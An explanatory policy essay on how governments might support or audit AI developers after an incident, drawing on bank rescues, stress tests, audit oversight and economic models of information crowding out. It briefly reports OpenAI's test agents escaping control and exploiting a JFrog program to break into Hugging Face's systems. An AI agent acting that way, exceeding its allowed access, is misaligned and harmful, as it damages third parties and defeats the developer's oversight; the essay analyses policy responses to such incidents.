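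Evidence from Germany suggests that how a government rescues a firm affects the risks the firm later takes. Duchin and Sosyura describe research on capital that the weakest 7% of German banks had to accept, along with close supervision. Those banks generally took less risk afterwards. The American programme turned weak banks away, so its approval was a kind of endorsement. A government that helps an AI developer should therefore avoid calling it a national champion or too important to fail, since such a statement could encourage risk-taking even if no money follows.

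### What exists or is on offer for AI

Most public help available to American developers in 2026 was technical. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements cover tests before and after release. Because five developers take part, none looks weak for accepting help, the same effect the Treasury wanted with its nine banks.

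Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can volunteer to let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026). The order provides for protection of trade secrets and model weights, but officials have yet to specify the details. It also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, that coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them, decides which repairs are most urgent and helps distribute the fixes. In a case like July's, a clearinghouse could warn everyone who ran the JFrog program that OpenAI's agents had exploited. Some commentators doubt that the Treasury should lead it, since AI and computer security are not among its main skills.

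Neither measure would have done much inside OpenAI, which never meant to release the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI needed help sealing its test systems and reading its own logs, and government security engineers could give that kind of help without any payment.

Computing power is a riskier form of support, because a developer could use it to train its next model sooner rather than to monitor its agents more thoroughly. Officials could limit this risk by running the monitoring on public machines instead of handing over computing credits. The federal government already gives some computing power to academic researchers through a pilot programme, and California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster.

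The most prominent argument about government support has been over money. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal backstop could make it cheaper to borrow for AI chips. She withdrew the word "backstop" within a day, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. The dispute was about funding growth rather than recovery from an accident. But a government that has guaranteed a developer's loans will lose money if the developer fails, so it has a reason to treat the company leniently after an incident.

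In an interview that autumn, Altman had also said that the government would end up as the insurer of last resort for AI, though he did not expect it to write policies as it does for nuclear power. Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) goes further and proposes compulsory public insurance. Developers would pay fees based on how dangerous experts think their models are, and the fees would help fund safety research. In principle this avoids moral hazard, because a careless company would pay more. But the fees would depend on the same guesses about rare disasters that make it hard to audit a model, and a fee set too low would subsidize the riskiest developer.

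### Subsidies or fines

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares subsidies with fines in a mathematical model. One developer sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. The firms bear the cost when the AI makes a mistake, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. The developer gains from safety work only through the fees it negotiates, so it may do less than would be best for everyone.

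Higher fines for accidents increase total safety work in this model, but they lower profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies increase both safety work and profits at public expense, if they go to the right party. Suppose each firm wants 100 units of safety work in total, including the developer's. If the developer does 60, each firm adds 40. If a subsidy raises the developer's work to 75, each firm cuts its own to 25, and the total stays at 100. To get more, the government would have to subsidise the firms or pay the developer enough to do more than 100 units by itself.

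Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly, and covers only harm to paying customers. Hugging Face was not paying OpenAI to keep its test agents under control, so no fee would have rewarded OpenAI for taking more care. Fines and lawsuits are better suited to harm to third parties.

### Help for the victims

The clearest request for support in 2026 came from a victim, Hugging Face. In a July post on X, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the agents' records and for a commitment of $100 million in computing power. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the computing power was meant to help build cyber defences. The request was not a lawsuit or a claim for damages, and two days later OpenAI had agreed to neither part of it, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face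 is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

Paying in computing power would suit OpenAI, because it could probably supply capacity with a list price of $100 million for less than that. It would suit victims less well, because a company that relies on its attacker for computing power may be slower to criticise it, and most victims need investigators, lawyers and replacement systems more than computing power.

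In a television interview, Delangue said that Hugging Face could not use a commercial model to fight the intrusion because the safeguards on such models block security work (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). So it ran an open model, one that anyone can download, on its own machines. He concluded that governments should support open models, which are also Hugging Face's business. A narrower remedy would be for developers to agree in advance to unlock their security models for victims under attack. Officials could keep the list of people entitled to request access.

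Hugging Face is also unusually strong financially for a victim. By September it had agreed to a $13 billion sale to Nvidia (Fortune, 2026). A small organisation can sue, but American courts often refuse to award compensation for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, and the legal bill could exceed the damage.

The part of Price-Anderson most worth adopting for AI would therefore be the rule that victims need not prove fault. A developer whose model breaks into a stranger's system could owe the reasonable cost of investigating and repairing it, regardless of who was careless. If the developer could not pay, a fund financed by all the large developers could. This would cost taxpayers nothing and would not weaken anyone's reason to be careful, as long as the fund later collected from the company at fault.

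### Safety work and survival

Officials can help a company make its models safer without helping it stay in business, but this is hard to do with money. Suppose a developer spends $200 million a year on safety, and a government gives it another $100 million to spend on safety. The company can cut its own safety spending to $100 million and use the money it saves to pay its debts. Total safety spending is still $200 million, and taxpayers have helped the company survive.

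To keep a company from using aid to replace its own spending, a government could pay only for work beyond what the company did before, although this rewards a company that used to do very little. Sending engineers instead of cash is simpler. If they rebuild a test environment, the company gets a better test environment and cannot divert the aid to anything else.

The government's response to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank is a reasonable model for handling a developer that is about to collapse. It protected every depositor, removed the senior managers and let the shareholders lose their money. For an AI developer, a public administrator could keep the models running while customers moved elsewhere, pay the security and monitoring staff to stay, and approve any buyer of the weights. Congress would have to create these powers. The cost would be limited because the administrator would keep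 the service running without trying to restore the company to health.

### Conditions

A government that decides to support the company itself should ask for something in return. The bank rescue provides some evidence on what works.

| Condition | What happened in 2008 and after | Use for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Change of management | New boards or chief executives at AIG, General Motors and Citigroup | Remove managers who ignored warnings; keep engineers who know the systems |
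| Public audit | Stress tests measured how much capital each bank lacked | Find out what needs repair before paying for it |
| Stake for taxpayers | Dividends and warrants produced a gain | Repays the public, but gives the regulator an interest in the company's sales |
| Access for evaluators | An inspector general audited the rescue | Lets outsiders see whether the repairs happened |

The most careful evidence is on how managers respond to the threat of losing control. If a bank missed six quarterly payments to the Treasury, the Treasury could appoint up to two directors to its board. *The Carrot and the Stick* (Pezone, 2023) found that cases of five missed payments were only 3.4% rarer than cases of four, but cases of six were 24% rarer than cases of five. Managers apparently found the money once their control was at stake. In 2013 the Treasury announced that it would stop appointing directors,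 and banks that had not yet missed six payments then let their capital ratios fall.

The Treasury appointed directors at only 16 of the 162 banks where it became eligible to do so. Those banks' profits rose and their share of bad loans fell compared with similar banks, though the Treasury may have picked banks that were about to improve. For an AI developer, the trigger for appointing directors could be a missed repair deadline instead of a missed payment.

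A public stake is harder to recommend, because a government that owns part of a developer loses money when it orders a model off the market. Still, taxpayers who take the risk should share the gain, and the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants in August 2025. Warrants that officials must sell by a fixed date would keep most of the gain for taxpayers and shorten the conflict of interest.

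Access for evaluators costs the least and does not depend on what the government owns. The 2008 law also created a special inspector general for TARP (SIGTARP), who could audit the programme and investigate fraud. SIGTARP's *Initial Report to the Congress* (2009) listed every investment up to 23 January 2009 and recommended more openness. The inspector general also criticised the programme itself, telling Congress in 2010 that markets were "more convinced than ever" that the government would rescue large banks. An office that reported only to the Treasury would have found it harder to make that criticism. An AI rescue would need a similar inspector, with the right to bring in outside evaluators and publish their findings.

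Conditions also have to remain in force if a company repays its support early. The original terms kept banks in the programme for three years unless they raised new capital, but Congress relaxed this in February 2009, and the strongest banks soon repaid and were freed from the limits on pay. An AI developer with rich investors could do the same within weeks. Its obligations should therefore last until an independent auditor confirms the repairs, even if the company returns the money sooner.

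## How audits and guarantees change the incentive to investigate

An audit gives outsiders free information about a developer, and a guarantee covers some of their losses if the developer fails. Both can reduce outsiders' incentive to investigate for themselves. When they investigate less as a result, economists call it *crowding out*. An audit can also have the opposite effect by making outsiders' own investigations cheaper or more useful.

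### An insurer decides whether to look

Suppose an insurer sells cover to companies that use a frontier developer's models, so it has to estimate how risky the developer is. Its uncertainty has a *variance* of 1, meaning that its squared error would average 1 if it relied on what it already knows. Suppose also that each unit of variance costs the insurer $1 million. All costs are in millions of dollars.

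*Precision* is 1 divided by the variance, and the precisions of independent pieces of information add up. The insurer starts with a precision of 1 and can run an investigation that adds a precision of 4 at a cost of 0.25. Investigating raises the total precision to 5, which lowers the variance from 1 to 0.2. The gain of 0.8 is well above the cost, so the insurer investigates.

Now suppose a government publishes an audit with a precision of 2. The insurer reads it for free, which raises its precision to 3 and lowers its variance to 1/3. Its own investigation would lower the variance further, to 1/7, but that reduction of 0.19 isn't worth the cost. The insurer doesn't investigate, so it knows less than it would have known without the audit.

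With an audit of precision a, the gain from investigating as well is

1/(1 + a) − 1/(5 + a) = 4 / [(1 + a)(5 + a)].

The insurer investigates while this is at least 0.25, which means (1 + a)(5 + a) is at most 16 and a is at most √20 − 3, or about 1.47. Above that, the insurer has only the audit, which leaves a variance of 1/(1 + a). This is lower than the 0.2 the insurer would have with no audit only when a is above 4. Audits with a precision between about 1.47 and 4 therefore leave the insurer worse informed than no audit would, while weaker or stronger ones leave it better informed.

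| Audit's precision | Gain from also investigating | Final variance if inquiry costs 0.25 | Final variance if inquiry costs 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 (no inquiry) | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.25 (no inquiry) | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.20 (no inquiry) | 0.20 (no inquiry) |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.14 (no inquiry) | 0.14 (no inquiry) |

The worst audit is one just above 1.47, which leaves a variance of 0.40, twice the variance with no audit. A developer that could choose its own audit and wanted to keep investigators away would pick this one, because it is the least informative audit that deters them.

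The insurer is better off with the audit of precision 2. It loses 0.33, all through uncertainty, compared with 0.45 before (0.2 through uncertainty and 0.25 for the investigation). People who relied on its findings, such as a hospital that treats a high premium as a warning, are worse off. The audit saves the insurer 0.25 but raises the variance by 0.13, so it does net harm if each unit of variance harms other people by more than about 0.875 in total.

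This may be why some theoretical work is more favorable to public information. Colombo and Femminis (2007), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Costly Information Acquisition*, found that more precise public information raises welfare as long as an extra unit of it costs no more to produce than an extra unit of private information. But a calculation that covers only the people who gather information leaves out the harm to anyone who relies on them.

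The result also depends on the investigation being all or nothing. Suppose the insurer could buy any amount of precision at 0.04 per unit. Without an audit it would buy 4 units, and with an audit of precision 2 it would buy 2. Its total precision is 5 either way, so the audit replaces some of the insurer's own investigation without reducing what it knows. An investigation inside an AI developer is closer to all or nothing, because investigators have to negotiate access and learn the systems before they find out anything. A researcher searching the open web for traces of stray agents can stop at any point, so an audit is less likely to reduce what they know.

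### Outsiders who watch each other

The insurer cares only about estimating the developer's risk accurately. Many investors also care about what other investors will think, because they may want to sell their shares. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study people who want their estimates to be both accurate and close to everyone else's. Everybody sees a public report, so it is a better guide to other people's views than private knowledge. People therefore rely on it more than its accuracy justifies, and any error in it spreads to their estimates.

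How much this matters depends on r, the weight people put on matching others. More precise public information does harm only if r is above 0.5 and the public precision is below (2r − 1)(1 − r) times the private precision. Suppose r is 0.75 and each person's private information has a precision of 4. With no public report, the average squared error is 0.25. A report with a precision of 0.5 raises the error to 0.33, and the error returns to 0.25 only when the report's precision reaches 2.

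In this model, the harm comes from people neglecting what they already know. Nobody stops investigating, because private information is free and its quality is fixed. Morris and Shin add that if people had to spend resources to get private information, they would have less reason to get it.

Svensson (2005) replied that readers had wrongly taken the result as a case against transparency. Svensson argued that more public information is good except in very special circumstances, and that a public report as precise as people's private information is always better than no report. In the example above, a report with a precision of 4 cuts the error to 0.17.

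*Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022) finds that when people can acquire any amount of information, better public information lowers the total amount of information if they want to match one another and raises it if they want to differ. An audit is therefore more likely to crowd out investigation by investors, who often follow each other, than by journalists and researchers, who get credit for finding what others missed.

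### Audits that make inquiry easier

Suppose the audit with a precision of 2 comes with verified data, such as a checked list of incidents and a random sample of logs, and this cuts the cost of the insurer's own investigation from 0.25 to 0.10. The gain of 0.19 from investigating now exceeds the cost, so the insurer continues to investigate. Its variance falls to 0.14, which is lower than either the audit or the investigation could achieve alone. Audits are then harmful only if their precision is between about 3.63 and 4, and none are harmful if the cost falls below 0.089.

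Verified data would help most where outsiders were not investigating at all. If an inquiry had cost 0.90, the insurer would not have investigated, and its variance would have stayed at 1. The same audit and data would have reduced that variance to 0.14.

Making a company easier to investigate can backfire if the company controls what the public learns. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, model an organisation that wants its audience's approval and must spend resources on the information it publishes. When the audience can check the facts more easily, the organisation may publish less and leave people to find the good news themselves. In some cases people check more often but end up knowing less. Officials who release data to help outsiders investigate should therefore also specify what the developer must publish.

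The subject of the disclosure matters too. *Good disclosure, bad disclosure* (Goldstein and Yang, 2019) studies traders whose buying and selling moves a company's share price, and a lender who uses that price to decide how much to invest. In its banking example, the lender already knows a lot about the quality of a bank's loans but little about how exposed the bank is to other banks.

- If officials publish more about loan quality, traders rely more on their private knowledge of the bank's exposure. The share price then reflects more of what the lender wanted to learn, and lending decisions improve.
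- If officials publish more about the exposure, traders rely less on their own knowledge of it, and the price becomes less informative. The lender still gains from the published information, but can lose more than that from the price.

The net loss occurs only if the published information is imprecise and the market was already good at pooling what traders knew. Goldstein and Yang assume that traders get their private information for free, don't mind risk and can take only limited positions. Their result and the insurer's problem both suggest that a very precise report is safe. They differ on vague reports, which don't harm the insurer because it still investigates, but they lead traders to start neglecting what they know straight away.

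By analogy, publishing an official summary of a developer's records is useful if the regulator already knows the records well, because outsiders can then concentrate on what the regulator is missing. Publishing a rough official estimate of how many outside systems the developer's agents reached is riskier. The evidence is scattered across the logs of many organisations, which may stop looking once they see an official number.

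An audit can also make an inquiry worth doing, because an outsider can combine the findings of both. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* (Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people earned money for guessing whether a jar was red or blue. Each jar held 100 balls, 60 of them in its own colour. Participants got four randomly drawn balls for free and could pay for five more. The paper reports that when one colour was more likely from the start, the promise that free information would come later made people buy more.

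An audit can make a customer willing to pay for a test they would otherwise skip. Suppose a person is 90% sure that a jar holds mostly red balls. Drawing four blue balls would not change the guess, and neither would drawing five, but eight blue balls out of nine would. Paying to draw five balls is therefore worthwhile only if the person will also get four free draws. Similarly, a customer who is almost sure that a developer is safe might pay for a test only because an audit is due. The insurer's calculation leaves out this effect because any reduction in variance, however small, is worth something to the insurer.

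In *The Crowding-in Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition*, Aoyagi finds that as public information in a financial market improves from a low level, traders first want more private information and then less.

### Guarantees

If there is no audit but a government guarantee covers a share g of the insurer's losses, investigating still cuts the variance by 0.8, but the insurer keeps only (1 − g) × 0.8 of the benefit. This must be at least 0.25 to make investigating worthwhile, so the insurer stops if the guarantee covers more than 68.75% of its losses. The variance then stays at 1, higher than under any audit in the table.

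Audits and guarantees also reinforce each other. With only an audit of precision 1, the insurer still investigates because doing so gains it 0.33. If a guarantee also covers more than 25% of the loss, the insurer stops investigating, which leaves a variance of 0.5 instead of 0.17. Officials who offer both after an incident need to consider them together.

A guarantee weakens the incentive to investigate only for the people it protects. If a government guarantees a developer's loans, the lenders have less reason to check on the developer. A cap on the developer's liability also gives its insurers less reason to check, but it leaves victims with more of the loss and so more reason to investigate.

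Some protection can be useful if outsiders would otherwise stay away. Camargo, Kim and Lester (2014) study government help for markets where trade has stopped, and find a trade-off between getting buyers to take part and keeping prices informative. The insurer faces a similar choice if it can refuse to sell cover. Suppose its premiums are worth 0.40, but it would pay 0.25 to investigate and lose 0.20 through uncertainty. Selling cover would leave it with a loss of 0.05, so it stays out.

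| Share of loss the government covers | What the insurer does |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | Refuses to sell cover |
| 25% to 69% | Sells cover and investigates |
| Above 69% | Sells cover without investigating |

Guarantees also change how people use information they already have. Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, study a government that watches a firm's share price to decide how to intervene. In their 2011 draft, risk-averse traders with free private information about the firm decide how much to bet. If the government gives mild help to weak firms, based partly on its own information, traders face smaller swings in value and bet more on what they know, which makes the price more informative than it would be with no help. In numerical checks, this held at least until the government covered 30% of a firm's estimated shortfall.

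This fits the insurer's behaviour, since the insurer has to pay for its information and the traders do not. A guarantee can make people more willing to act on what they know and less willing to learn more.

Bond and Goldstein find that the effect of transparency depends on what the government plans to do. If it plans mild rescues, publishing its findings about a firm makes the firm's market price less informative, because traders no longer gain from a rescue that responds to facts the price doesn't yet reflect. Publishing its aim, such as how weak a firm must be to get help, makes the price more informative. If the government plans to close weak firms, publishing its findings also makes the price more informative. An AI regulator that expects to restrict careless developers rather than rescue them therefore has less reason to withhold audit findings. Siemroth, an economist at the University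 of Essex, also concludes that policy makers whose decisions strongly affect a company's value should publish what they know before trading starts.

These results apply only to companies whose shares trade. Google's and Meta's share prices also reflect their large advertising businesses, so a safety problem at one of their AI labs might barely move them. Even where prices are useful, Bond and Goldstein warn against using them to replace inspectors, because when rescues are mild, better official information also makes the price more informative. Asking the company is no substitute for inspection either. Before rescuing Anglo Irish Bank, the Irish government asked its executives to estimate the bank's losses, and recordings later revealed that they had lied.

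### Outsiders who share what they find

So far we have considered only one outsider. If several outsiders can investigate and all of them publish their findings, each has a reason to wait for another to do it. After one has investigated, a second investigation gains only 0.09, so at most one is worth its cost.

Suppose two outsiders must each decide whether to investigate without knowing the other's choice. If they behave alike, each investigates with a probability of about 77%, and there is a 5% chance that nobody does. With ten outsiders, each investigates with a probability of 14%, and the chance that nobody does rises to 22%. Having many potential investigators therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will investigate, even before there is an audit.

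Lukyanov and Safaryan also find that wider sharing can lower the total information people end up with. The participants can still be better off because they spend less on checking. As with the insurer, that calculation leaves out anyone who depends on the results without taking part.

Sharing the cost works much better than sharing only the findings. With an audit of precision 2, ten insurers that split the cost of 0.25 would each pay 0.025 for a gain of 0.19. Three insurers are enough to remove the whole range of harmful audits, because each would pay about 0.083, which is less than the smallest gain in that range, 0.089. A nonprofit evaluator that publishes its findings can do the same for a wider public if enough donors fund it.

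### Journalists, researchers and rivals

Many people investigate AI developers to get a story, publish research or inform the public, rather than to price a risk. In the model, these motives add a reward for investigating that doesn't depend on the variance. With an audit of precision 2, a reward of 0.06 is enough to keep the investigation going, and a reward of 0.16 eliminates the harmful range.

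An audit can also change the reward for investigating. A clean report makes a later exposé more newsworthy, and a list of missed warnings gives reporters leads. But a thorough audit can leave little new to report. A researcher who spent six months studying a developer's logs would lose much of the credit if officials published the same findings first. Officials could reduce this risk by announcing in advance which questions the audit will cover.

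### Outsiders who need permission

An outsider who is willing to investigate may still be unable to, because the evidence is on the developer's servers and the developer decides whether to give access. Suppose customers buy less when they are uncertain, so that the developer loses 1 for each unit of variance in their beliefs, and that it loses 0.5 through staff time and embarrassing findings if it lets investigators in. With no audit, an outside investigation cuts the variance by 0.8, so the developer gains by allowing it. After an audit with a precision of 2, the investigation would cut the variance by only 0.19, so the developer does better to refuse, and it can cite the audit as its reason.

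Lowering the cost of inquiry doesn't help an outsider in this position. Any developer whose cost of opening up is between 0.19 and 0.8 would invite investigators before the audit but turn them away afterwards. The remedy is a right of access that the developer can't withdraw after passing the audit.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, reach a similar conclusion about voluntary openness. In their model, an AI vendor chooses how easy it will be to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm. The vendor makes itself exactly as easy to audit as its customers' purchasing rules require, because going further would cost money and make it easier for a regulator to prove a violation.

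### Audits for show

Burnat and Davidson use the term *proxy compliance* for cases where a vendor meets the visible requirement but still does too little to prevent harm. This can happen when enforcement needs evidence that the vendor partly controls, and when customers find it hard to switch suppliers. A customer who can't credibly threaten to leave has less use for evidence of a problem, and so monitors the vendor less.

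In one numerical example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. With customers locked in and no independent audit, the chance is 37%. It falls to 27% if customers can switch more easily. Adding a strong independent audit reduces it to zero, and customers then stop monitoring because there is nothing left to find.

That last result is the best objection to the insurer's arithmetic, which treats the developer's risk as fixed. If an audit makes the developer safer, less outside scrutiny may do no harm. But the effect depends on the audit leading to penalties and being much better than the required documentation. In the example, the harm disappears only when the independent audit exposes the vendor to a little over twice as much enforcement as the documentation does when customers do no monitoring. Burnat and Davidson's numbers are illustrative, and their model covers a single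 vendor at one point in time.

They also warn that companies may adopt audits to gain legitimacy, and that auditors and the companies they audit can both benefit from looking rigorous. Such an audit could leave the insurer more uncertain than no audit would. Suppose it rates every developer as average, whatever the auditor finds, while the insurer believes that the report has a precision of 2. The insurer thinks its variance is 0.33 and doesn't investigate. Its true variance is still 1, five times what it would have been with no audit, because it would have investigated.

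If the insurer knew the audit was worthless, it would ignore the report, investigate and get back to 0.2. The harm therefore depends on people trusting the audit, and they are more likely to trust one with a government's name on it. Officials could pay a few outsiders to repeat a random part of each audit, much as independent technicians rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat. These checks could expose a worthless report even if everyone else had stopped investigating.

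## Evidence on whether public audits make scrutiny more informative

Governments have barely begun to audit AI developers, so nobody has measured whether public audits improve outside scrutiny of AI or crowd it out. But they have examined banks, accounting firms and local politicians for years, and economists have studied what outsiders did with the results.

Researchers cannot measure scrutiny directly, so these studies use proxies such as how many analysts follow a bank, how sharply share prices react to news, and whether voters punish a corrupt mayor.

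### The Federal Reserve's tests of large banks

The Federal Reserve ran its first stress test in 2009, began testing the largest American banks every year in 2011, and published more detail over time. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015) covers nine dates up to 2015 on which the Federal Reserve released information about the tests. For each date, the study includes 17 to 23 tested banks and 39 to 53 untested banks with more than $10 billion in assets.

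Earlier studies averaged the abnormal returns of the tested banks and got mixed results. But if a test shows that one bank is stronger than investors thought and another is weaker, one share might rise by 3% and the other fall by 3%, which averages to zero even though investors learned something. Flannery and colleagues therefore averaged the sizes of the movements, ignoring their direction.

By this measure, tested banks' shares moved more than usual on all nine dates, and the difference was statistically significant on seven. The abnormal movement over three days averaged 2.75% at tested banks and 2.38% at the others. Trading in the tested banks was also heavier than expected given the market's overall volume. The reaction was larger at banks with more debt or larger losses in the financial crisis, which are the banks investors would most want to know about.

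The share prices of untested banks reacted more strongly to the results if they normally moved in step with those of the tested banks. Investors seem to have used the results to judge the whole industry. People who price default risk learned less, since the cost of insuring the banks' debt moved unusually only in 2009.

The direct evidence on crowding out concerns equity analysts, who research companies for investors and forecast their earnings. The banks in the original group each gained more than four analysts on top of the two or three that large banks gained generally. If official results had made the analysts' research less valuable, some should have stopped covering the tested banks. The analysts' forecasts did not become clearly better or worse, and the forecasts did not bunch together.

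The main reason to doubt this result is that the tested banks were the country's biggest, which investors had other reasons to watch closely after 2008. Flannery and colleagues controlled for size, but the comparison banks were still smaller and less central to the crisis. The tests also took place mostly in calm years when few banks failed, so the study can't show what analysts would do if official results were regularly alarming. Flannery's coauthors Hirtle and Kovner worked for the New York Fed.

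### When the results stop being news

Outsiders learn little from a test whose results barely change from year to year. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared the losses that the Fed projected for 18 banks in successive tests. Across banks and loan types, the projected dollar losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests had a correlation of 0.99, out of a maximum of 1.

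Much of that comes from bank size, because a bank with ten times as many mortgages will probably have the larger loss every year. Loss rates, which remove the effect of size, matched less closely, with a correlation of 0.58 between the 2012 and 2013 tests and 0.74 between 2013 and 2014. The results were becoming more predictable, but one year's loss rates still did not fully predict the next year's.

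Glasserman and Tangirala found that the results for the more severe scenario in the Fed's 2014 stress test could be almost entirely predicted from the results for the milder one. Each scenario specified 28 economic variables over nine quarters, so the two would be expected to affect different kinds of lending differently. But Bank of America's projected losses were a little more than 25% higher in the severe scenario for all seven types of loan, and a similarly simple relationship fitted nearly all of the 30 banks.

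On the day after the 2014 results, shares of banks with higher projected loss rates did not fall relative to the others. The correlation between the loss rates and the unexpected part of the share-price movement was 0.12, which is not statistically significant. This seems to conflict with Flannery and colleagues' finding that shares still moved unusually in recent years. But the Fed also published projections of each bank's income and capital, and investors may have reacted to those instead. A comparison of 17 banks on a single day could also easily miss a real effect.

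Results can be predictable for a good reason, because if a bank's loans change slowly, its projected losses should too. Glasserman and Tangirala worry that banks will learn to do well on one familiar test while taking risks it does not measure. They suggest using more scenarios and making them more varied.

### Banks that published their own tests

In *Bank Stress Test Disclosures, Private Information Production, and Price Informativeness*, Heitz and Wheeler (2021) found the opposite effect on analysts in a later group of banks. From 2015 to 2017, banks with between $10 billion and $50 billion in assets had to run their own stress tests on a scenario the Fed supplied and publish some of the results. Heitz and Wheeler compared these banks from 2011 to 2017 with banks below $10 billion, which never had to run or publish the tests.

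Share prices and trading volume moved more than usual when a bank published a test, so the tests gave investors new information. But outsiders did less research over the following years. On average, a publishing bank lost 0.81 of its 16.4 analysts, or about 5%, relative to the comparison group. Nearly all the loss was among analysts who had been making forecasts for more than a year. Analysts who followed the publishing banks in 2014 and later dropped them had an average of 12.1 years of experience, compared with 10.6 for those who stayed.

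The remaining analysts' forecasts also became more similar, and Heitz and Wheeler estimate that they contained less information known to only one analyst. The forecasts were no less accurate on average, so the change may be harmless. The published tests may have given everyone, with little effort, information that several analysts had been working out separately.

Share prices are evidence against this explanation. Heitz and Wheeler measured how closely each bank's share price followed the whole market and the banking industry. A price that mostly follows them reflects little information about the individual bank. After publication began, the publishing banks' share prices followed them more closely than before, relative to the comparison group.

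If the tests had only revealed how risky each bank was, its share price should also have responded more steadily to the market afterwards. Heitz and Wheeler found weak evidence that the response became less steady, and concluded that the market had lost information, including some that bank supervisors could have learned from prices. The measure is imperfect because a share price that moves independently of the market may reflect rumours rather than knowledge.

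Igan (2021), discussing the paper at a Federal Reserve conference, raised the more serious problem that the number of analysts following the publishing banks was already falling before the banks had to publish anything. Some of the later decline might therefore have happened anyway. The comparison group was also a poor match. Banks below $10 billion had about six analysts each, and an analyst's reasons for dropping one of them may differ from the reasons for dropping a bank with 16. Heitz and Wheeler got similar results after matching banks on capital, loan quality and share valuation, but Igan noted that size could still matter. The paper's data stop in 2017, when the requirement ended, so they can't show whether the analysts came back.

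Neither study of analysts has a fully convincing comparison group, since both compare banks of different sizes. Outside research grew on the largest banks, where the Fed produced its own figures from confidential data, and shrank on the smaller ones, where the banks produced the figures. This suggests that who runs the tests may matter. The pattern would fit the insurer example, in which a rough audit does more harm by discouraging inquiry than a precise one does, but differences in size or in the years covered could explain it just as well.

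A loss of 5% is small for a bank with 16 analysts. It would matter more in AI, where very few organisations can evaluate a frontier developer from the inside. If one left, outsiders could lose most of their information about a particular risk.

### Inspecting the auditors

Accounting offers a different kind of evidence, because the government checked the auditors. Companies that sell shares to the American public must have an outside firm audit their accounts. Until the early 2000s, audit firms reviewed each other, usually every three years. After several accounting scandals, including Enron's, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect audit firms instead. The board inspects large firms every year and smaller ones every three years.

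Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, asked whether investors then trusted companies' accounts more. When a company reports earnings above or below what analysts expected, its share price usually moves. Investors who doubt the figures will react less, so a stronger reaction to the same surprise suggests greater trust.

Inspections began in 2003 and reached different companies at different times. For the large audit firms, Gipper and colleagues compared 4,289 American companies with 579 foreign companies listed on American exchanges, whose auditors the board was not yet inspecting.

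Before the inspections, an earnings surprise of 1% moved the share price of an American company by about 3.7%. Afterwards, the same surprise moved it by about 4.4%, an increase of almost 20% after allowing for changes at the foreign companies. The effect was not significant when inspectors finished their first, limited visits in 2003. It became clear only after the first full inspections, when investors had had time to read the reports and audit firms to change how they worked.

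The main threat to this finding is that the law that created the board also changed many other rules, and investors might have become more trusting as the scandals receded. But Gipper and colleagues found that the effect was even stronger among companies exempt from the law's costly new audits of internal controls. It was also not concentrated among former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, where any recovery in trust should have been largest.

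The researchers also repeated the analysis on small audit firms, which the board inspected in a staggered order over three years. This let them compare companies whose auditor had already been inspected with companies whose auditor had not yet been, without using foreign companies. The result was similar, although this sample was much smaller. The strength of the results depends partly on how the researchers treat extreme earnings surprises. Gipper and Leuz had both held research or advisory roles at the board, which did not fund the study.

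This study is probably the most carefully designed of the financial market studies, but it measures what investors believed, not whether they were right. An inspection regime that only looked strict could also raise trust. Gipper and colleagues cite other research finding that inspections improved audits of companies' internal controls, so some of the extra trust was probably deserved.

When inspectors criticise an audit firm's quality controls, the board publishes the criticism only if the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months. All four of the largest firms received such criticisms after their first inspections. The board also never reveals which companies' audits it looked at. Investors therefore became more responsive without seeing most of what the inspectors found, apparently because they knew that somebody with the power to punish had looked.

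The equivalent in AI would be a public body that inspects the organisations evaluating developers. No current rules create one, although the licences in the FRONTIER Act come close. Inspecting groups such as METR and Apollo Research could bring large gains, because customers have few ways to tell a careful evaluation from a careless one.

### Audits that voters could hear about

Some of the best evidence on published audits comes from Brazil, because a lottery decided which municipalities were audited. In 2003 the federal government began auditing how randomly selected municipalities had spent federal money. It published the findings and sent them to the media. Every municipality in a draw had the same chance of selection, so mayors could not use connections in the capital to avoid an audit, and auditors could not concentrate on places with a bad reputation.

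Ferraz and Finan (2006), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, used the timing of the audits to measure the effect of publishing the results. Some municipalities were audited before the 2004 municipal elections and others afterwards, so they could compare mayors with the same level of reported corruption. The only planned difference between the two groups was whether voters had the report when they voted. The sample covered 373 municipalities, according to *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil*, a summary by the research network J-PAL.

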